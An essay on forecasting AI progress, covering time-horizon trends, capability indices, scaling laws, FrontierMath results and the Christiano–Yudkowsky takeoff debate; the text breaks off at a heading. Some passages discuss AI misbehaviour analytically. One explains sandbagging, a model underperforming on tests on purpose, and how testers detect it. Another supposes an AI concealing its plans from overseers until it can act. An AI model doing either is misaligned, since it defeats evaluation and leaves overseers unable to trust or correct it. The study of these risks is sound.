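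Longer tasks are expensive to add. Hiring three professionals at $100 an hour to each attempt a month-long task costs about $50,000, and some of the professionals may fail. METR has often had to estimate how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In the January suite, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about the errors in these human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time is less sensitive because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles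 and the rate of growth stays the same. The one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test is more worrying, because it would make the doubling time wrong as well. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their times would be too short for exactly the tasks that separate the newest models.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may also add more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each length of task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early GPT-4 models had horizons of 3 to 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of an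 hour, so some of the rapid growth between them may have occurred because difficulty hardly rose over much of that range. This can't explain the later growth from an hour to a working week.

Work that has no automatic check raises a different difficulty. Most of METR's tasks have one, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test on it. The November update added more open-ended work, which people have to score. Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tasks, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. A graph that combined such results with coding scores would have no natural unit, because we have no reason to think that longer arguments are harder to judge.

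### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can keep measuring progress after models outgrow a benchmark by linking many benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together from all available results. On each benchmark, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. If two models both score 99% on an easy test, that test barely distinguishes them, so the index relies more on a harder test where they score 30% and 60%. Old and new models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as a chain of other models with overlapping tests connects them.

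Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index has no maximum, and scores are meaningful only relative to one another. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, 16 points above GPT-5. At the earlier rate of five points per doubling, that is 3.2 doublings. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes in METR's January estimates, so 3.2 doublings give about 33 hours, close to the working week that METR found. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both measures depend heavily on coding, so they could easily be wrong together, like the two cost forecasts.

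A single score also leaves out differences between fields. Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The software score is probably more relevant to forecasting automated AI research.

The index has risen faster since 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. The index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests had all accelerated. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Stewart reports that the index was still climbing in October 2026.

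The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on that kind of work. Epoch suggests this may be why, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. If the explanation is right, AI progress has sped up most where developers trained models most, and a forecaster should hesitate to apply the faster pace to other kinds of work.

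Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate, because several accelerating curves did about as well as the two lines. Its candidates ranged from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Curves that agree closely over three years of data can give very different dates for advanced AI. The pace may also be changing again, since METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

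*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the acceleration may not be real. The essay compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines the spacing, so the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. People also design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the speed-up in 2024 could be an artefact that the index and the time horizon share. Epoch's claim that ten points mean the same anywhere on the scale is indeed an assumption. But some evidence of rapid progress since then doesn't depend on a scale. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The essay gives more reason to doubt a precise slope than to doubt that AI has been improving unusually fast.

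### The biological-anchors model

Before these measures existed, the best-known forecast of this kind extended trends in computing power. In 2020 Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her model worked in four steps:

1. Estimate how much calculation a human brain does each second.
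2. Use biology to estimate the training compute that a comparable system would need. The lowest of these "anchors" was the calculation one brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the calculation that nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Most of those in between combined the size of a brain-like neural network with estimates of how much data it would need.
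3. Reduce the requirement over time as algorithms improve.
4. Project the price of computing and the largest sum a developer would spend, and find the chance in each year that the biggest affordable training run is big enough.

Cotra's median was about 2050, but it depended largely on how much weight she gave to each anchor. If effective compute grew tenfold every three years, going from the lowest anchor to the highest would take 51 years.

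Yudkowsky criticised the model in 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI system will need, much as an engineer can't work out how much fuel an aeroplane will burn from the energy a bird uses. He compared the report to the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast, which matched computers to the brain's processing power and arrived at about 2010. The objection is strong against the model's date but weaker against its broader assumption that neural networks would keep improving with more computing power. That assumption has held up well so far.

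In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because of what she had seen AI do and partly because she had lowered the threshold she was forecasting. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to bring about the rest. By 2026 she was forecasting from time horizons instead. In November she wrote that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

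### Choosing the finishing line

Cotra's 2022 revision shows how a forecast date can move when its target changes. Dates extrapolated from time horizons also depend on the target chosen, because nobody knows what horizon amounts to advanced AI. The dates below start from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Task length that counts as arrival | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
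|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

Reasonable arguments support each row. Cotra points out that very long tasks are usually collections of shorter ones. A company always divides a year-long software project among its staff, for example, though nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among ten people. If the division were perfect, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others, and the lower rows would be irrelevant. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for strangers to carry it out might take two months.

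The line might also be much further away than the table suggests, because METR's tasks come mostly from software and advanced AI has to do far more than software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in a field is a thousand times shorter than in software, that field is ten doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, catching up would take another three years, or longer if progress in that field were slower.

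Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that horizons may grow more slowly even in AI research. Naam found that benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own use of AI, a gap of about five doublings. The gap was also widening, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Adding 18 months to every forecast date would correct for a constant gap of five doublings, but no fixed correction works for one that keeps widening.

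Another approach is to give models real work and see whether the results are good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. The index could rank the six models, but it could not show how many more points any of them needed to meet that standard. Epoch may learn that number for its own work when a model passes, but the number may be higher for an employer with different work.

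## Checking whether new abilities show up on tests in advance

An index that ranks models does not show when a model will first manage a particular kind of work, which is often what a planner most needs to know. Before training a model, developers can predict quite accurately how well it will guess the next word of a text, but they are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do.

### What scaling laws predict

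During pre-training, a network assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. That token contributes 0.69 to the average if *p* was 50% and 4.6 if *p* was 1%, so a lower loss means better predictions.

A *scaling law* relates the loss to the size of the training run. As *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes, the loss follows a power law in training compute, in the number of parameters and in the number of training tokens. For compute, a common form is

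L = E + A / C^α

Here *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and *α* from small training runs. Suppose *E* is 1.7, *α* is 0.15 and a small model has a loss of 2.7, which is 1.0 above *E*. Ten times as much compute multiplies that 1.0 by 10^−0.15, or 0.71, so the loss falls to 2.41. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.20 and then 2.05. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a model that uses a thousand times as much compute before paying to train it.

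A language model's loss is an average over all text, so it can hide a large change in one skill. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a hard multiplication, and the probability the model assigns to those answers rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned to multiply, but its loss has fallen by only ln 99 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a loss curve.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

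*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and large ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models below a certain size do no better than random guessing, while larger ones do far better. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks. Anyone who extrapolated from the small models' flat scores would have predicted that the large model would fail too.

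In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls the "mirage" hypothesis. Many of the tests gave full marks for a perfect answer and nothing for an almost perfect one. With a measure that changes smoothly, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token, most of the jumps became steady improvement.

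Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99^100, or 37%. In the table below, the error rate halves every six months.

| Month | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.003% |
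| 6 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 18 | 1.25 | 28% |
| 24 | 0.6 | 53% |

A tester who gave the agent 100 whole tasks in month 6 would probably see no successes, but counting errors per step would show that the error rate had already halved. From that, the tester could calculate that the agent would have an even chance of finishing a task about 18 months later.

That calculation requires the number of steps and assumes that the agent can't repair its mistakes. If an agent with 90% reliability learned to catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability would rise to 99%, and its chance of finishing would jump from 0.003% to 37%. It would still make as many mistakes as before, so a tester who counted only mistakes would miss the change.

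### Which curve matters for warning

An AI usually has to complete a whole task for the result to matter. A proof with one false step among 100 proves nothing, and a program that almost breaks into a computer steals no data. The consequences can therefore arrive suddenly even if reliability per step improves smoothly. They may arrive earlier where a person can supply the missing step, as when a mathematician repairs a nearly complete proof. To predict when whole tasks will succeed, a forecaster should measure reliability on the individual steps.

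Smooth scoring can also mislead. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues objected that the probability of the correct option is the wrong measure for a multiple-choice test. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 5% to 20% while its probability for a wrong one rises from 10% to 40%, the measure improves but the model still picks the wrong answer.

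They made a similar objection to the Brier score. On four-option questions, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, adding up the squared errors for all four options. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, which is half the error, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

Du and colleagues found that some abilities still appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous measures. Wei and colleagues had also used measures that give partial credit on three tasks in which models write out their answers, and the jumps remained under every measure. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the sudden rises, but not all.

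Researchers also disagree about what to call an ability that jumps on one measure and rises smoothly on another, a question that *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises. For advance warning, the name matters less than whether anyone chose the smooth measure beforehand, because a smooth curve found after the ability has appeared comes too late to warn anyone.

### How well researchers can predict test scores

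One way to get from loss to abilities is to look for a second curve that connects the loss to the score on a particular test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and looked for a close fit to a simple curve:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here *y* is the score, *x* measures the model's error in predicting a reference text, and the other letters are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, fell as models improved, or were too noisy or had too little trend to extrapolate.

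Small choices in a study's setup changed the results. Three of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second study behaved differently there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. When Lourie and colleagues measured prediction error on computer code instead of web pages, the training data that had looked better for one task looked worse.

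"Breakthrough" was only one of the five irregular patterns, so the 39% figure does not mean that the other 61% of abilities arrive without warning. Many of the models were also tiny by current standards, with a billion parameters or fewer in the second study. But the result shows that a forecaster can't assume a new task will have a smooth curve just because other tasks do.

Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because the ups and downs on single tasks partly cancel out. *Capability Salience Vector* describes a 2024 study by Owen, which found that scores on two large collections of tasks followed an S-shaped curve and that prediction errors shrank as he included more models. Predicting averages helps someone who wants to know how capable models will be in general, but a planner worried about one dangerous skill needs a prediction for that skill.

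Work in 2026 has not solved the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) calls reliable prediction of this kind a continuing challenge and proposes training a neural network to make the forecasts instead of choosing a formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity of progress but don't eliminate it. It also describes a more encouraging finding, that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, whatever their size or design. This finding is less useful for predicting the next commercial model, because companies keep changing their data.

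### The rise in mathematics

Mathematics gives the best recent test of how much warning these measures give. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured most of the scores below, and the final Tier 4 score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

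| Date | Best models tested | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2024 | Several | Under 2% | Not yet released |
| October 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 29% | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026, corrected test | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026, corrected test | GPT-6 Astra (Tier 4) | 94% | 98% |

AI then began to solve problems that no person had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the first major results. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with help from Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody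 had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade.

In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples.

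On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that AI had matched the world's best high-school students at the mathematical olympiad. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the wave of solved problems has no precedent in the history of science.

### What an observer could have inferred in late 2025

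The best advance sign on FrontierMath was how many problems models had solved at least once. In Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3, the model's best score was 29%, but it solved 46% of the problems at least once. Together, all the models Epoch had tested had solved 57%. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) argues that if a model can solve a problem once, later models will probably solve it reliably. Epoch had also projected that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, and they passed that level in June.

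The corrected test makes this success harder to judge. Stewart reports that Epoch fixed errors in 42% of the problems after an audit, and that scores rose across the board. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the old test had marked right answers to all 128 of those problems as wrong, the highest possible score would have been 57%, the same share that models had collectively solved by October 2025. The old test probably did accept right answers to some of the faulty problems, so the real maximum was somewhat higher. Even so, an observer who thought the unsolved 43% was still beyond AI would have been badly wrong.

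The same method, counting the problems solved at least once, gave much less notice on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that by October 2025 models had solved only nine of its 48 private problems (19%) in any run. Less than a year later, a single model scored 98% on the corrected version. The count shows which abilities are about to become reliable, but not which new ones a better model will have.

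Tests on unsolved maths problems gave almost no advance sign of new abilities. At the start of 2026 Epoch AI released a pilot set of 14 such problems, described in its *FrontierMath*, and thought AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think showed little promise on them. The models could usually solve easier versions with known answers, but sometimes recognised a real problem as open and gave up. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved none either, according to Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 cracked a 20-year math problem*.

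A score of zero on 14 problems is weak evidence that a model can't solve problems of that kind. A model that could solve 5% of them would have a 49% chance of solving none of the 14 (0.95^14). But if a company could cheaply try the same model on 4,000 such problems, it would get about 200 solutions, enough to transform the field.

The all-or-nothing arithmetic also shows how the rise on FrontierMath could have preceded the wave. If an open problem takes ten steps in a row, each as hard as a typical FrontierMath problem, a model with a 29% chance of completing each step would solve it about once in 240,000 attempts, while a model with a 94% chance would solve it 54% of the time. An observer in late 2025 could have used this to predict that success on open problems would rise very steeply at some point. Predicting when would have been much harder, because nobody knew how many steps a typical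 problem needs. If it needs 30, the success rate at 94% per step is only 16%.

Todd did not expect this. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. His doubt was reasonable in 2025, since FrontierMath measured only the first ability. But there was also evidence against such a gap. Researchers whose system reached gold level at the 2025 mathematical olympiad told Scientific American that letting it think for hours instead of minutes had brought surprising gains. Developers still had plenty of room to increase thinking time.

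Even experts who had seen the summer's results did not expect those that came in October. One October result was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". The partial result gave only 45 days' warning before the full hypothesis was resolved.

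The number of Erdős problems marked as solved would have been a poor guide to AI's mathematical ability in 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but the site had only just found or checked the solutions. Reports of AI successes can also mislead, because companies seldom announce the problems that AI fails to solve. Unless companies also report how many attempts they made, readers can't tell whether a rise in announcements comes from better models or more attempts.

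Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. They chose 68 open Erdős problems and gave each model $300 per problem to find a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of similar quality by August. Models can therefore score low on this test even while AI steadily produces important results. A later rise in scores would be easier to interpret than another run of announcements.

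By July 2026, AI had not invented new theory to solve a mathematical problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that even the most impressive AI results up to then had applied known techniques, and that inventing new theory would be a significant further step. Epoch can't say in advance which of its open problems require new theory, so mathematicians will have to read the solutions to find out.

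### How a test can miss an ability

A low score can result from how people ran the test. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI got 11% from the same model. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, or that the two groups may have tested different sets of problems. Anyone who relied on the lower figure could have underestimated the model by a factor of about three.

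Scores also depend on the tools and token budget a model is given. When Epoch gave GPT-5 ten times as many tokens to work with, its score rose from 25% to 29%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch's comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had. A careful tester can try several set-ups and report the best result, but that result is only a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone else may find a better set-up after its release.

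A test is contaminated when a model has seen its problems or their answers in training. Contamination usually makes scores too high, but it can also hide progress. Suppose a model has memorised 60 of 100 answers and can't solve the other 40 problems. If it then learns to solve half of those 40, its score rises from 60 to 80, and a large new ability looks like a modest improvement. People who know the test is contaminated may dismiss even that rise.

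Testers can check whether a model has memorised answers by keeping some problems secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, but Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results give little reason to think that memorised answers explain the rise in scores.

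Open problems reduce the risk of contamination, because the literature contains no complete solution to copy. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in the form the proof checker requires, especially if the checker's library lacks the standard results the argument depends on. The model would then fail their test despite having real mathematical ability.

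A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous skill from testers, or a model might hold back on its own if high scores would lead people to restrict it. This is a greater concern now that models can more often tell a test from real use.

Testers can detect crude sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) when a model scores far below chance. On 200 questions with four options each, random guessing should produce about 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 6. A model that gets only 20 right can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. A model that deliberately gets 50 right would pass this check, but testers can then train it briefly on correct answers. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably already had the ability, because so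 little training is unlikely to have taught it the subject. This second check doesn't work for open problems, because nobody has the correct answers to train the model on.

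## Weighing the arguments for and against a sudden jump

Poor tests can make steady progress look sudden, but some people think progress itself will jump. Most of their arguments come from a long dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky that began on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people, with no single moment of arrival. Yudkowsky expected a roughly human-like AI to far surpass people within a few hours to a few years of being built. The two later collected the exchange in a book, along with their 2011 in-person debate and a 2013 report by Yudkowsky on how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

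Hanson's version of the gradual view became less relevant as machine learning overtook brain emulation. Christiano restated it for machine learning in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and his replies to the arguments for a jump are still the standard ones.

### Humans and other apes

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about seven million years ago, and the two species' brains are still much alike. Yet only humans developed mathematics and spacecraft. If a small change to a brain could produce such a large jump in ability, a small change to an AI system might do the same, and developers make small changes all the time.

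Astral Codex Ten adds that neuron counts grew about fourfold between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and about fourfold again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase had dramatic results. Seven million years is also only about 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years that animals have been evolving, and the same fraction of AI research's roughly 70-year history is about one year.

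Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the abilities we now measure. In a passage quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success hardly depends on designing technology or doing science, so there may have been simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills but that natural selection would not have favored. Evolution can't look ahead, and it acts on individuals, who gain little by passing knowledge to the next generation. AI companies look for useful abilities directly, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak.

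Yudkowsky answered that nobody selected humans for building nuclear plants either. Evolution shaped their brains for chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out good enough for physics. He concluded that some designs bring a very wide range of abilities at once, whatever their designer was aiming for. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepted that simple, powerful changes probably existed and asked whether people would fail to find the equivalent changes for AI.

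So far the evidence mostly favours Christiano. He expected AI to become general while it was still much weaker than people, which Yudkowsky also thought "very plausibly true", and language models did develop that way. Early ones would attempt almost any written task but did most of them badly. However, companies very much want models that learn on the job and haven't managed to build them, so demand for an ability does not guarantee that it will be found early.

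### One missing component

Some machines do nothing useful until every essential part is in place. If general intelligence works like that, and current AI lacks only one part, adding it could turn a mediocre system into an extremely capable one. Yudkowsky's example was an AI project that fails until somebody mentions the right training technique.

Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time. He didn't expect it to happen to the best system in the world, because its builders have already found the easy improvements.

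Go is a good test of this reply. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Christiano attributed the leap to increased spending. Individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs, and then Google's DeepMind put a large team and a lot of computing power behind AlphaGo. He thought progress would look much smoother if playing strength were plotted against research spending, though he admitted that he did not know the details. AI now attracts so much investment that no newcomer could raise spending by a similar factor.

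Yudkowsky replied that total investment is the wrong measure, because a heavily funded field can still contain neglected ideas. Companies were already spending billions on software when about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of that size was trying to build anything like it.

Even an essential component need not cause a jump. Suppose a system's usefulness is the product of the quality of its ten parts. If nine are perfect and the tenth works at 1% of its potential, the whole system works at 1%. If engineers then raise the tenth part to 3%, 10% and 30%, the system improves in the same steps. A jump requires the first working version to be good already, and Korzekwa found that first versions are usually poor. Outsiders might still not see these steps, because a company could go through all of them with internal models before releasing anything.

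### A critical point

In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission causes an average of *k* further fissions. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If a reaction starts with a million fissions, its 10,000th generation will have about 45 fissions if *k* is 0.999 and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001.

Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could behave the same way. If each improvement an AI makes enables slightly less than one more of the same size, progress gradually stops, but if it enables slightly more than one, progress keeps accelerating. Two almost identical designs could have very different results.

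Astral Codex Ten objects that a reactor loses neutrons, while an AI that improves itself keeps what it has gained. Christiano objects that people are already improving AI, so the process doesn't have to wait until AI can sustain it alone. Suppose people make 100 improvements a year, and the number AI makes doubles every six months. A year before AI catches up with people, it makes 25 and the total is 125 a year. When it catches up, the total is 200, and a year later it is 500. Progress speeds up a great deal, but there is no sudden jump when AI overtakes people, and anyone counting improvements would have noticed the change at least a year earlier.

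Yudkowsky accepts that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, but he denies that the interval must be long enough to matter. He has suggested that it could be a month or even an hour. The two men's disagreement on this point is about speed, and measuring AI's contribution to research can help to settle it.

Christiano also said he would expect a jump if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly began to. All the acceleration they had held back could then happen at once. A rule that banned such use for three years and then lapsed could have this effect.

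### Hardware waiting for an algorithm

A company that has just trained a model already owns enough chips to run many copies of it. For example, if training used 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten, the company can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. If someone discovers how to make AI truly intelligent, and the method needs only a small part of the computing power available, they could immediately build a much larger version or run it much faster. Yudkowsky has imagined a working artificial brain that its makers enlarge a hundredfold by using a hundred times as many chips.

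The reply is that companies already use these chips to train and run the best AI they know how to build, so a new algorithm adds only its improvement over the one it replaces. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, one that is ten times as efficient equals about two years of progress, and one that is 1,000 times as efficient equals a little over six. A huge jump therefore requires a huge discovery, and Christiano would expect somebody to find a less efficient version of it first.

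Existing hardware does remove a delay, since a company could move a better algorithm onto its chips within weeks. This argument is therefore most worrying when combined with the previous ones. If a missing component exists and its first version works well, the company that found it could use it throughout the company without waiting for new hardware.

### The case in "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano's replies all depend on a general argument about invention. A slightly worse version of most inventions is easier to build than the full version. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as valuable, someone will build the worse version first. Very powerful AI should therefore come before incredibly powerful AI. Christiano argues that very powerful AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military strength as the incredibly powerful AI that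 follows.

He also put the argument in terms of money. Suppose a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that amount should have bought an AI that could radically transform the world, and its owner would have made enormous profits for six months. Investors would take that opportunity, so the weaker system should come first.

The argument against a sudden jump is weakest where it assumes that slightly worse technology has slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Concealment is a dangerous example. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because it would be caught if it acted. An AI that can hide all of them might be only slightly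 better, but it can act, and the people in charge would see no trouble from either AI until the second one did.

A small gain in reliability per step can turn almost certain failure on a long task into frequent success, which supports Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump. Christiano's case for gradual progress is stronger for products, because customers will pay for an assistant that needs correcting. His argument gives planners good reason to expect weaker AI before stronger AI, but less reason to expect that smaller disasters will come before a major one.

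### The debate of 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented at length on Christiano's essay in an online chat, and the two then argued until after midnight. They spent much of the time trying to find a prediction they disagreed on.

Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in one field after another. Poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before AI became powerful enough to end the human era. Investment in AI research and hardware would grow from roughly $100 billion a year to trillions. Once AI's output in a field matched people's, AI would take something like a year, rather than a few weeks, to become twice as effective. He added that if AI could suddenly become dangerous, products that earn $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly.

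Yudkowsky expected little economic warning before advanced AI. He thought regulation would prevent AI from having large effects on medicine, housing or transport, so world output would stay close to its trend until AI killed everyone. The fatal system, in his view, might be an odd prototype at the edge of the field that had never made any money. He also thought Christiano's predictions were too easy to satisfy, because in hindsight someone can always find earlier systems that resembled the final one.

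Christiano complained that if a theory predicts normal life followed by sudden catastrophe, observers have nothing to check beforehand. He also said Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for past surprises unless he could say what his view ruled out. Yudkowsky replied that he had been more specific about what happens after AI leaves the human range than about how it gets there. He may have been describing honestly what he knew, but this makes his view hard to test early enough for the result to be useful.

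By late 2026, Christiano's description of the path had held up better than Yudkowsky's. Coding assistants improved version by version, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached combined revenue of $100 billion a year after several years of growth that outsiders could follow. But that growth was much faster than Christiano had imagined. He had suggested that revenue from OpenAI's coding model Codex might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. In 2025 alone, the yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose more than sixfold. Yudkowsky was right that AI could become impressive without much effect on total output. Neither result shows what will happen near the end of the path, where the two views differ most.

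Astral Codex Ten judged that Christiano had the stronger argument, but readers moved towards Yudkowsky. In an informal survey, the median answer went from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The olympiad bet

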